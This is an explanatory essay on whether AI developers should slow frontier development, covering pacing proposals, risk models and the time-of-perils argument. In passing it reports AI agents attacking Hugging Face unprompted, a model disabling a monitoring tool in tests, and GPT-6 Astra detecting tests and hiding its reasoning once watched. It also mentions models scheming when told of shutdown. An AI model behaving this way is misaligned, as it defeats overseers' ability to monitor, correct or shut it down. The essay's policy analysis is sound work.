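# Putting safety first during the transition to advanced AI

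## What putting safety first means and who has to decide

Safety-first prioritisation is a standing policy under which a developer of advanced AI puts safety ahead of speed, revenue and market position whenever they conflict. The few companies that develop such AI are known as frontier laboratories, and the largest in the West are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The policy matters most during the transition period, between AI that assists human experts and AI that exceeds them in every field, because its supporters think a catastrophe is most likely then. By catastrophe they mean an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI.

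Safety research competes with a laboratory's other work for scarce computing power, or compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a laboratory divides its compute among three uses: serving customers, making models more capable, and research that makes models less likely to cause harm. Compute used for safety neither earns money nor advances the next model. Safety research also competes with the other two uses for skilled staff and time.

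### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the whole industry to slow down. He had long described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company that builds carefully and succeeds commercially leads its competitors to compete on safety too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concluded that this was no longer enough, and that companies would also have to slow their gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

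Amodei gave two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. This is called recursive self-improvement. He did not claim that the industry had reached full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. The second reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The attack did little harm, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation to support this.

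Each of the two reasons depends partly on the other. Fast progress would be less alarming if AI systems reliably did as asked, and misbehaviour would be less alarming if the systems improved slowly enough for engineers to repair them.

Amodei said that slowing down to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment, which means getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. He did not estimate how large the reduction would be. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger, and sees Amodei's view as a reason for optimism but not enough for a regulator to rely on.

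How the time would be used is also why Amodei rejects the best-known earlier proposal. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recounts that in March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show the faults that researchers need to understand. This is a strong argument about alignment research, but it is weaker for the other use of time that the essay names, public deliberation about how society wants to use AI, which could have begun in 2023 as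 well as in 2026.

More than 1,300 employees across the US frontier companies had already made a similar request in a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan examine the letter in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The heads of rival companies added their support within hours of the essay's publication on 12 September, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through.

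These replies commit their writers to little. Altman promised to match one part of the plan, access for independent evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither his reply nor Musk's fully endorses the plan. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

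### Three strengths of the policy

People who agree on putting safety first can still disagree about nearly every actual decision, because the phrase covers policies of very different strength.

In the mildest version of putting safety first, a developer raises the share of its compute, staff or budget that goes to safety work and otherwise carries on. One of the options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, works this way. In the example that Gan analyses, a company must devote at least 70 percent of its compute to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. That would be a drastic change for any laboratory, but the rule would not change with how dangerous the models turn out to be. Gan describes rules of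 this type as fixing the dates of development and letting the risk vary.

A stronger policy sets a fixed limit on risk and lets development continue only if it meets stated safety conditions, even if that changes the schedule. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. A conditional commitment is a developer's promise to stop or add safeguards at a stated level of capability or risk. Its value depends on its wording and on who decides whether the developer has kept it.

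In the strongest version of putting safety first, safety overrides every other aim, and no amount of revenue or market position can justify an increase in risk. Read literally, this forbids almost everything, since nobody can reduce the risks "to precisely zero", as Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A usable version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, and the developer does not proceed while there is doubt. Putting safety first could also mean minimising either the danger from the developer's own models or the danger to the world. These aims can conflict if a less careful rival would fill the gap the developer leaves, because stopping would reduce the danger from its own models while continuing might be safer for the world.

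A company might have a finished model with one unresolved test failure. In a few trials out of a hundred, the model has switched off a monitoring tool, and the engineers cannot find the cause. A rival plans to launch a comparable product next month.

- A laboratory that has only enlarged its safety share puts more people and compute on the fault. The launch date remains a commercial decision, and management may keep it and hope to repair the model afterwards.
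- With a conditional policy the outcome turns on the text. If the rule bars release while a monitoring failure remains unexplained, the launch waits until the testers have an explanation. If the rule covers only help with biological weapons, say, the model passes and the laboratory releases it.
- Where safety overrides other aims, the laboratory holds the model back whether or not any rule foresaw this fault, and the rival's launch makes no difference to its commercial reckoning. It also has to settle matters that a release rule may leave out, such as whether its own staff should go on using the model and whether to train a successor by the same method.

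Something close to this happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode that argues for a slowdown, testers found that Astra recognised about half of its tests as tests, which makes its good behaviour in them hard to interpret. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after someone told it that people were reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe. OpenAI had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test further, at considerable expense, but it still released Astra. On this account, OpenAI gave safety real resources, but any conditions it applied did not require an answer to the testers' doubt, as an override would have.

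A conditional policy can also include terms for relaxing its own requirements. According to the same episode, a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Amodei supports continued development on the condition that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they have done so. In his November follow-up he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Critics find this too optimistic. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts rather than argues that competent engineering and moderate caution will reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei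 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50, but after reading the November follow-up he thought 85 was fairer. Häggström wants the car to stop. He is right that a lower speed is no safeguard by itself if the edge could be anywhere. Slowing down helps if developers can use the extra time to find out where the dangers are, and Amodei's case depends on that.

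### Pause, pacing, risk and lead

A pause stops the training or use of more capable models for a set time, such as the six months proposed in the 2023 letter, or until developers meet some condition. The public can keep using existing models during a pause. Pacing slows gains in capability without stopping them, as when a company cuts the compute it spends on building stronger models so that its safety researchers can catch up. People in the debate use these terms more loosely. The AI Futures Project lists a mandatory temporary pause that covers models used only inside the company as the first of four options for *pacing*, while Amodei insists that pacing does not mean halting. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses "pacing" in an "if-then" sense, in which nothing slows until automated AI research passes a danger threshold, and then resources move elsewhere, for instance into spreading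 the AI that already exists.

Delaying a finished model's public release to test it for longer is a separate measure. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because the laboratory keeps developing AI in the meantime.

Whether slowing down makes anyone safer depends on the difference between state risk and step risk, which EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. For example, the longer a company keeps an unreliable model in use, the more chances the model has to do damage. Step risk comes once, with a particular move, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan points out that a pause removes the step risk while it lasts, but the state risk of the models already in use continues. Pacing spreads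 the same steps over more months, which leaves the step risk unchanged and adds state risk.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Over two years at the same hazard, the probability is about 21 percent. Slowing down therefore raises the total risk unless safety research during the added months lowers the hazard enough to outweigh the risk those months add, so Amodei's question about what to do with the time has to come before the question of how much time to take.

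A developer's lead is how long its nearest rival will take to match its present model. It limits how long the developer can delay before a rival overtakes it. Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work so closely. A month of delay may therefore shorten the lead by less than a month, because a follower has less to copy when the leader slows down.

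### Who can decide what

One developer acting alone can legally increase its safety share, hold back a model, delay a training run or let outsiders inspect its work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law before starting. But a single company controls only its own pace, and it can slow down only until the next laboratory, which may also be American, catches up. Every week of delay gives competitors a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers, as the 80,000 Hours episode describes, so each company may sincerely favour a slowdown and still refuse to go first.

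Developers can remove part of that pressure by slowing down together. They then compare themselves with developers outside the agreement, which for the American companies mainly means Chinese laboratories. Amodei wants the frontier companies of democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and Hassabis linked the essay to Google DeepMind's call for an industry-wide standards body. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* notes that agreements among competitors to hold back a product can break antitrust law, and that Amodei asks for waivers. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, argues that the result would be a cartel that protects Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers.

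Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and asks why the industry should police itself, especially at the urging of the company that is winning. Both objections are reasons not to leave the pace of AI development to a private agreement among the companies that profit from it, but they don't show that a slower pace would fail to reduce risk.

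Governments can bind companies that would rather not take part, which is why Amodei himself considers regulating all US frontier companies the most effective method. His November essay sketches five principles for a law. Governments can also change the lead through controls on chip exports, or make it matter less through agreements with other governments. Only governments could carry out some proposals. *AI 2040: Plan A*, another plan from the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Researchers interviewed by Nautilus would have manufacturers switch, for perhaps ten years, from chips that can train frontier models to chips that can only run existing ones.

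A government can have the power to decide without being ready to use it. President Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The Democrats then won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. A developer that waits for a law before making its own decision may therefore wait through much of the period when that decision matters.

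Whoever decides has to answer several questions in order. The first is which failures to avoid, including those caused by haste and those caused by delay. The second is whether the danger is temporary, since a permanent danger would call for a different policy. The decision-maker then has to weigh the harm of delay against the chance of catastrophe and estimate how much risk a slower pace would remove. Next comes what rivals will do, because that determines how much of its lead a developer can give up. Only then can the developer divide its staff, compute and time. The last steps are to write rules that hold under pressure and to find ways of telling whether the strategy works.

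## Name the failures on each side of the narrow path

Haste is the obvious danger in the transition to advanced AI, but caution can do lasting harm too, so several writers describe the safe course as a narrow path with a different kind of failure on each side. They disagree about what the two failures are, so a measure that is safe according to one version can lead to failure according to another.

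### Three versions of the picture

ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in every field), used the phrase as the title of its October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*. The plan has three phases. In the first, safety, countries pass laws and create institutions that keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, stability, they add international institutions so that the rules survive rivalry between states and rogue projects by governments or private groups. In the third, flourishing, scientists lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control, including a way to measure intelligence and engineering methods that make systems safe by design.

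Human extinction lies on one side of ControlAI's path. The failures on the other side are less clear. ControlAI wants countries to agree on a response together because it sees dangers in one party imposing a solution on the rest, and the last phase of its plan shows that it does not want to give up advanced AI for good. ControlAI's later document, *Designing the DIP* (Direct Institutional Plan), adds the danger that a small elite gathers power in the hope of steering AI responsibly. ControlAI still treats extinction as much the greater threat, and its path stays far from that side.

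In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, the technology critic Tristan Harris (2025) describes two directions society could take with the power of AI. In "Let It Rip", companies publish their models, governments deregulate, and every business, laboratory and teenager gets the full benefit. The probable result is chaos, with floods of fakes and fraud, easier attacks on infrastructure and new biological dangers. In "Lock It Down", a few trusted companies or a state keep the technology to themselves, and the probable result is dystopia, because nobody can check those who hold it. Harris wants a path on which "AI's power is matched with responsibility at every level".

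Harris's two sides mostly concern who holds the technology rather than how fast it improves. A company can move towards "Lock It Down" by keeping its best model to itself, even if its research continues at full speed, or towards "Let It Rip" by publishing an old model without building anything stronger. Harris also warns that this picture depends on people being able to control AI, which he doubts because models have lied and schemed when told they would be shut down. People could therefore lose control of AI on either side of his path.

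In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing around 2027, with 50 million people who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and can take ten actions for each of ours. A national security adviser would have five worries about it. The country might have hostile aims, terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or company might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could wreck the labour market, and the speed of change might destabilise society in ways nobody has foreseen.

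Near the end of the essay, Amodei describes how reducing one of these dangers can worsen another. Taking time to build AI carefully conflicts with the need of democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. The tools that democracies build to stay ahead could be used for tyranny at home, and an overreaction to bioterrorism could produce a surveillance state. There are more than two dangers to avoid, so the image of a path with two edges is a simplification.

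### Sorting failures by whether they are permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a way to compare these failures. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He has four classes:

- Human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity, by which he means productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.
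- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches that maturity.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity gets there with good prospects and later destroys them.

Bostrom's list doesn't favour caution or speed as such. People usually fear that haste will lead to extinction or flawed realisation, but a halt that never ends could cause permanent stagnation. Many other harms, including very large ones, fall outside all four classes because people could recover from them.

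### Failures of too little caution

The older explanation for loss of control is that developers train a model on many tasks, and gaining power helps with almost all of them. A sufficiently capable model therefore comes to seek power, and people are in its way. Amodei thinks this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text and do not pursue one narrow goal. His own explanation, which assumes less, is that training produces behaviour nobody predicted, some of it persistent and coherent, and some of it destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game where it must defeat everyone else.

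The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that the number of goals makes no difference, because power is useful to a system with a hundred aims as well as to a system with one. A machine that followed a code of virtue could also decide that it ought to become more powerful. The dispute affects how likely the failure seems more than what it would look like, since both explanations end with a capable system that people cannot correct.

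Engineers can retrain or switch off a weak model that misbehaves, but not one that can stop them. Loss of control is then permanent and may end in extinction. Amodei points out that testing may not reveal the misbehavior, because models behave differently in different circumstances. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building general AI smarter than people, Aguirre (2025) calls the decision to build such systems "momentous and irreversible" and wants humanity as a whole to make it.

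In misuse, the model does what a dangerous user asks. For example, it gives someone who wants to kill many people expertise that few have, such as how to make a biological weapon. Other barriers are weak. Zvi cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Amodei thinks the best objection to this worry is that the people most drawn to mass killing are often disturbed and erratic, and may never use the help competently. But Zvi observes that the damage from such attacks varies widely. The first competent attack could do more harm than all the earlier ones combined, so a decade without a serious attack would be poor evidence of safety.

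A society can recover from most attacks, though it can't bring back the people killed. Releasing a model may be harder to undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone may already have a copy.

Humans could gradually lose influence without a hostile machine or a malicious user. Dean Ball describes one way this could happen in *The Silent Consensus* (OpenAI, November 2026), which is adapted from a Harvard lecture. Ball heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, but the views are his own and not the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture better than people do, even people assisted by AI. Human managers only slow such a company down, so they have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If the same thing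 happens across the economy, competition gradually removes commerce from human control. Ball allows that people might do very well if the machines cared about them, but people would no longer be making the decisions.

The same process could reach the state. In his August 2026 essay *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that rulers have always had to bargain with the public because they needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A government with autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres could manage without that bargain. Amodei similarly thinks democracy rests partly on the economy's need for ordinary people. He hopes taxes and philanthropy can limit the damage, but Zvi doubts that any distribution of wealth would preserve the public's leverage.

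Better alignment alone would not prevent this. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 as the company's own position, concedes that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI therefore proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Critics call the opposite course, planning to let AI take charge, "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike disavows it. But Zvi says that the companies have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Ball's mechanism does not depend on anyone holding this view, since each manager only has to respond to the competition.

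At first, people can reverse the process. A company, for example, can put a manager back in charge and accept the cost. Later, people may no longer have the power to reverse it, and the result would be what Bostrom calls flawed realisation. The change may become permanent without a recognisable date, so a developer or government that waits for clear harm will probably act too late.

### Failures of too much or badly aimed caution

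The most obvious harm of caution is that people go without AI's benefits in the meantime. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's belief that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Amodei expects that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade. If that progress arrives five years later, people who die during those years will never benefit from it, even though society eventually will.

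The benefits a cautious policy gives up depend on what it restricts. Aguirre would prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, but would keep developing what he calls Tool AI for medicine, science and education. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would likewise halt dangerous advances while allowing today's safe uses to continue. Both proposals would give up far less than a ban on AI in general. Aguirre's may still give up more than he suggests, because autonomy and generality are much of what would make an AI system a good medical researcher.

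A halt would lead to permanent stagnation only if it outlasted the reasons for it. A ban creates an agency to enforce it and industries that have adapted to it, and officials run less personal risk by renewing it than by lifting it and turning out to be wrong. Bostrom ranks permanent stagnation with extinction because both would forfeit most of what the long-run future could hold. ControlAI's 20-year ban would fall far short of permanent stagnation, provided that it ends.

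A legislature can repeal a ban on advanced AI as long as it is free to do so and someone still knows how to build the technology. Stagnation would be permanent only if something else prevented a reversal, such as a worldwide dictatorship or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Excess caution could contribute to either, for example if a disaster that advanced AI would have prevented struck during the ban. But caution alone seems unlikely to cause permanent failure.

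A more serious objection to caution is that it could concentrate power. If only a few trusted organisations are allowed to build the strongest systems, they gain an advantage over everyone else, and the monitoring that keeps others out can also be used to watch citizens. Past monopolies of power needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. AI could remove that need, as Ball argues, which would make a monopoly very hard to undo.

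Haste can also concentrate power. Aguirre expects the present race to leave a handful of giant companies in control of much of the economy, and these might take over governments or be taken over by them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and his co-authors want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their plan would give society time to prepare for several problems, including concentrated power in countries and companies. A developer therefore can't avoid concentrating power simply by moving faster, and the objection that caution concentrates power applies mainly to forms of caution that put fewer people in charge.

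Caution can also give an advantage to reckless developers. The companies most willing to hold back are usually the most careful ones, so when they do, customers, staff and influence over industry standards pass to others, and the leading companies become less careful on average. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Amodei's version of this worry is mostly about China. A company can win back lost customers, but if a rival has meanwhile built a system that nobody can control, the result is a permanent loss of control.

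### Whether the middle is safest

The picture of a path suggests keeping an equal distance from both edges. That follows only if the two edges are equally dangerous. Suppose that a developer can choose any level of caution x from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), and that harm grows faster the closer it gets to an edge. Let A be the expected harm with no caution, meaning the probability of failure multiplied by how bad the failure is, and B the expected harm with maximum caution. A simple formula for the total is

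A(1 − x)² + Bx²

which is lowest at x = A/(A + B). If A and B are equal, the best choice is the midpoint. If A is 9 and B is 1, the best choice is x = 0.9, where the expected harm is 0.9. At the midpoint it is 2.5, which is worse than the 1 that maximum caution would bring. With the values reversed, the best policy lies close to no caution at all. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a list of failures on both sides does not settle how careful to be. One has to estimate A and B.

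Reversibility should weigh heavily in those estimates, because a developer can usually start again after waiting too long, but not after losing control of a powerful system. Aguirre's plan relies on this difference, since it leaves people free to build more powerful systems later. OpenAI disagrees with him about whether to keep building smarter AI now, but it makes a similar judgement when it says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The argument is strongest for measures that delay development without deciding who will rule afterwards, because the concentration of power that some cautious policies bring could also be permanent.

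Zvi accuses Amodei of a false symmetry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticises both people who deny the risks of AI and "doomerism", which he describes as thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Zvi calls this "asymmetric bothsidesism in a situation that is very clearly asymmetric the other way". He thinks the people who warn of extinction make ordinary arguments about likely physical consequences, and that Amodei misdescribes those arguments to look like the reasonable man in the middle. Zvi also objects that Amodei grants that AI might kill everyone but offers only a path to "slight moderation".

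Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Zvi quotes, adds that Anthropic has reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company wrote that signs of a dangerous situation might be sudden and hard to spot, so developers should assume they were in one until they had enough evidence that they weren't. In 2026 Amodei set stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger as the condition for much more significant action.

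The best defense of Amodei is that his argument doesn't depend on the dangers being equal. He writes that the country of geniuses might be the most serious security threat in a century, and that it would be absurd to shrug it off. But he claims that burdensome measures can backfire. They may coerce people who turn out to be right, provoke a political backlash that blocks later rules, or reduce one danger in a way that increases another. All of that could be true even if loss of control were by far the worst outcome. Zvi partly agrees. He thinks the 2023 letter calling for a pause was a mistake, and that intervention should be as surgical as possible, provided it is sufficient.

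Amodei's later conduct also shows that he meant what he said about evidence. He changed his position after the attack on Hugging Face. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

But the same events count against his January essay, which called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later he was asking the industry to slow down. When the essay came out, Zvi complained that Amodei said nothing about building the capacity to slow down in case it became necessary. He looks right in hindsight, since that preparation would have had little downside and could have begun in January. Stewart's point about the burden of proof also stands. Waiting for stronger evidence is safe only if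 the evidence arrives while people can still act on it, and in July it happened to come from an attack that did little harm.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, proposes that society instead aim for what it calls viatopia, a condition from which many good futures remain within reach. It warns against both steering towards one narrow idea of a perfect society and fixing problems piecemeal as they appear. Viatopia would let people deliberate well, help them achieve what they value, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. Forethought calls this list of features provisional, and the aim is vaguer than a path. But it lets a decision-maker ask whether a measure leaves people able to correct it, which is a better test than whether the measure falls in the middle.

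### Measures that trade one danger for another

Centralising development shows the problem most clearly. If one organisation, or a few under a single authority, built all the most advanced AI, it would have no close rival and could take as long as it needed to work on safety. There would also be fewer models to guard against theft and fewer sites to inspect. Loss of control and misuse would both become less likely, but the risk of concentrated power would rise because the organisation would hold a technology that nobody else had. If it made a serious mistake, no other organisation would have comparable systems to detect the mistake or respond to it.

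Ball warns in *These Parchment Barriers* that AI could free rulers from their dependence on the public. Yet *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile report in the student publication The Harvard Salient on his October lecture, describes him as willing to restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry. The report objects that a government-run monopoly would then decide who benefits. If it reports him fairly, his remedy for machines displacing people would increase the danger that some people will dominate the rest.

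ControlAI makes a similar objection to plans that try to put AI in responsible hands. Its main example is Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, which gave OpenAI a grant in exchange for a seat on the board. ControlAI says that when the funder's influence at OpenAI faded, people close to it helped found Anthropic. If so, an attempt to put careful people in charge of one laboratory ended with two laboratories competing. ControlAI wants legislatures to ban superintelligence openly, which would give far more people a say. The ban would still need inspectors with the power to find and stop secret projects, and someone would have to supervise those inspectors.

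OpenAI's statement of 30 November praises competition among AI developers because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. In *The Silent Consensus*, competition drives managers to hand their companies over to machines. Both claims can be true. If a government breaks up an AI monopoly to protect the public from its owners, the renewed competition may speed up the process that leaves the public with no influence over the economy, unless the government also sets rules on what companies must leave to people.

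## Check whether the danger is temporary

A developer that puts safety first loses revenue and market position. A company might accept those losses for a few dangerous years but not for ever, so the case for a special period of caution depends on the risk being high now and much lower later. If the danger is permanent, a short emergency effort would achieve little, and developers need a standard of care they can maintain indefinitely, as airlines do.

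Philosophers call this assumption the time of perils hypothesis. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering powers that could destroy them. Some limit those powers and survive, while others perish. Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had outgrown its wisdom. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the related idea that people now live at a "hinge of history", an unusually influential time. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and considers AI whose goals conflict with ours the largest single source of that risk.

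### What a later drop in risk is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much depends on the later drop. He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

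v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century, and at 0.1 percent it is worth nearly a thousand times as much.

Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk, r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, or v/r in total. Multiplying the two gives a gain of f × v, which doesn't depend on r. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove, but the future being saved has a lower expected value because later centuries are just as dangerous.

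With v = 1, r = 20 percent and f = 10 percent, the chance of survival rises from 80 to 82 percent. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century's value.

Thorstad tries several ways of making this number larger. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, the same act gains only 4.5 times the value of the present century. In the original model, an act that cut the risk by 10 percent in this century and every future one would gain five-ninths of the present century's value. A 90 percent cut in every century would gain 45 times the present century's value, which is still modest beside the claims people make for preventing extinction.

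A drop in risk changes the result far more. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one, surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries. Raising the chance of survival by the same two percentage points then gains 200 centuries, which is 2,000 times the gain when the risk stays at 20 percent.

The drop also has to come soon, because people who survive this century must otherwise survive more dangerous ones before they reach safety. For a dangerous period of N centuries, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

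f·v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·S

where S is the value of a future at the lower risk. The first term can never exceed the value of one century, so almost everything depends on the second, which shrinks by a fifth with each extra century at a risk of 20 percent. The table gives the gain, in centuries of value, from removing a tenth of this century's risk. The column for one century follows from the formula, and the others are Thorstad's own figures.

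| Risk per century after the drop | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 percent | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

This argument still leaves reason for caution. If extinction threatened eight billion people with a probability of 20 percent, removing a tenth of that risk would save 160 million lives in expectation, whatever happened in later centuries. Thorstad accepts that the benefit to people alive today may justify some measures, and his argument does little to weaken the case for those. It does count against the claim that reducing existential risk is vastly more important than anything else. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, Thorstad (2023) concludes that a high estimate of the risk threatens to make that claim false.

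### Reasons to doubt that the risk will fall

People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology. But future technology will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why people will get better at managing technology faster than technology gets more dangerous. Thorstad examines three explanations and finds none of them sufficient.

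Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad asks how much greater wisdom could reduce the risk. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population united with all the others, its government would care about twenty times as many people, but the large values in the table require the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Governments could also represent future generations better, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

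Thorstad thinks the best argument is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. It borrows from the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that countries pollute more as they begin to grow rich and less once they are rich enough to care. In Aschenbrenner's model, one part of the economy produces goods and another produces safety. The risk rises with the output of goods, C, and falls with the output of safety, H, in proportion to

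C^ε × H^(−β)

where ε and β measure how strongly each output affects the risk. As people grow richer, an additional purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well moves workers and researchers into safety. If the appeal of additional goods fades quickly enough, and if ε is not much larger than β, the risk eventually falls towards zero.

Thorstad objects that the risks that worry people most come from advances in technology rather than from consumption, and technology improves both parts of the economy at once. Safety research can itself be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks that risk is large enough to make the research a bad idea. The model also assumes that society allocates its resources well, but safety benefits everyone, so each country would rather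 let others provide it. AI laboratories have the same incentive, because each would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe it caused.

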